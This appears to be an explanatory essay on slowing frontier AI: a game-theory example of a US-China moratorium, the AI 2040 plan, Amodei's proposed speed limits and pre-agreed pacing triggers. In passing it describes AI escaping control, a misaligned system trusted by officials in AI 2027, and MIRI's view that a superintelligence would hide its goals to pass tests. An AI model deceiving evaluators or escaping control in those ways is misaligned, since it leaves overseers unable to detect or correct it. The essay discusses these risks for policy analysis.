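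*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium can serve a country's own interest if losing control would be costly enough. A simple example shows why, and why promises alone might fail. Suppose a moratorium is worth 20 units to each of two countries. If both race, each has a 40 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and there is a 20 percent chance that AI escapes control and costs both of them C:

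Racing: 0.4 × 100 − 0.2C = 40 − 0.2C

Both prefer the moratorium if C is above 100. But a country that cheats while the other keeps its promise has an 80 percent chance of the prize, so cheating is worth 80 − 0.2C, which is more than 20 if C is below 300. If C is 200, both countries want the agreement but are tempted to break it, so they need a way to check on each other. If China and the United States came to believe that C was 500, neither would want to race, even if the other did nothing to verify compliance.

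The parties would also need to know when the agreement ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests starting by surveying American and Chinese experts about the risks and the most promising ways to address them, although it says the answers will probably be contradictory at first.

The AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*, assumes that people will eventually build superintelligence but would delay it until 2040. It calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly. Axios reports that the companies would share everything except their models' internal settings so that outsiders could check their work. The plan responds to *AI 2027*, in which secrecy and a lead of a few months push officials into trusting a misaligned system. Spreading power among companies and countries would also make a coup harder.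 But more organizations would know how to build dangerous AI, so the plan depends heavily on the agreement holding for more than a decade.

Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it. In September 2026 he proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democracies then coordinate safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that they then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. In November he added principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His two reasons were the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, so the plan addresses misaligned systems that developers could detect and correct with more time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models available, but that an extra year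 or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If each round of testing and retraining takes four months, that would allow three to six more rounds.

Whether those rounds would be enough depends on how hard alignment is. Six rounds could make a large difference if developers can find faults in tests and fix them. But if a superintelligence would hide its goals until it could win, as MIRI expects, developers might only learn to build systems that pass the tests. Amodei rejects a complete halt because he thinks it is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also runs a company that would lose a great deal from a halt. OpenAI's leaders have likewise proposed moving limits instead of a halt.

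People who disagree about these risks could still prepare to slow AI development later. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Those tools would be useful for a ban, a long delay or a brief pause, and developing them commits nobody to using them. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on what would trigger a change of plan, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. A skeptic who thinks that won't happen for decades gives up very little by agreeing to that trigger now.
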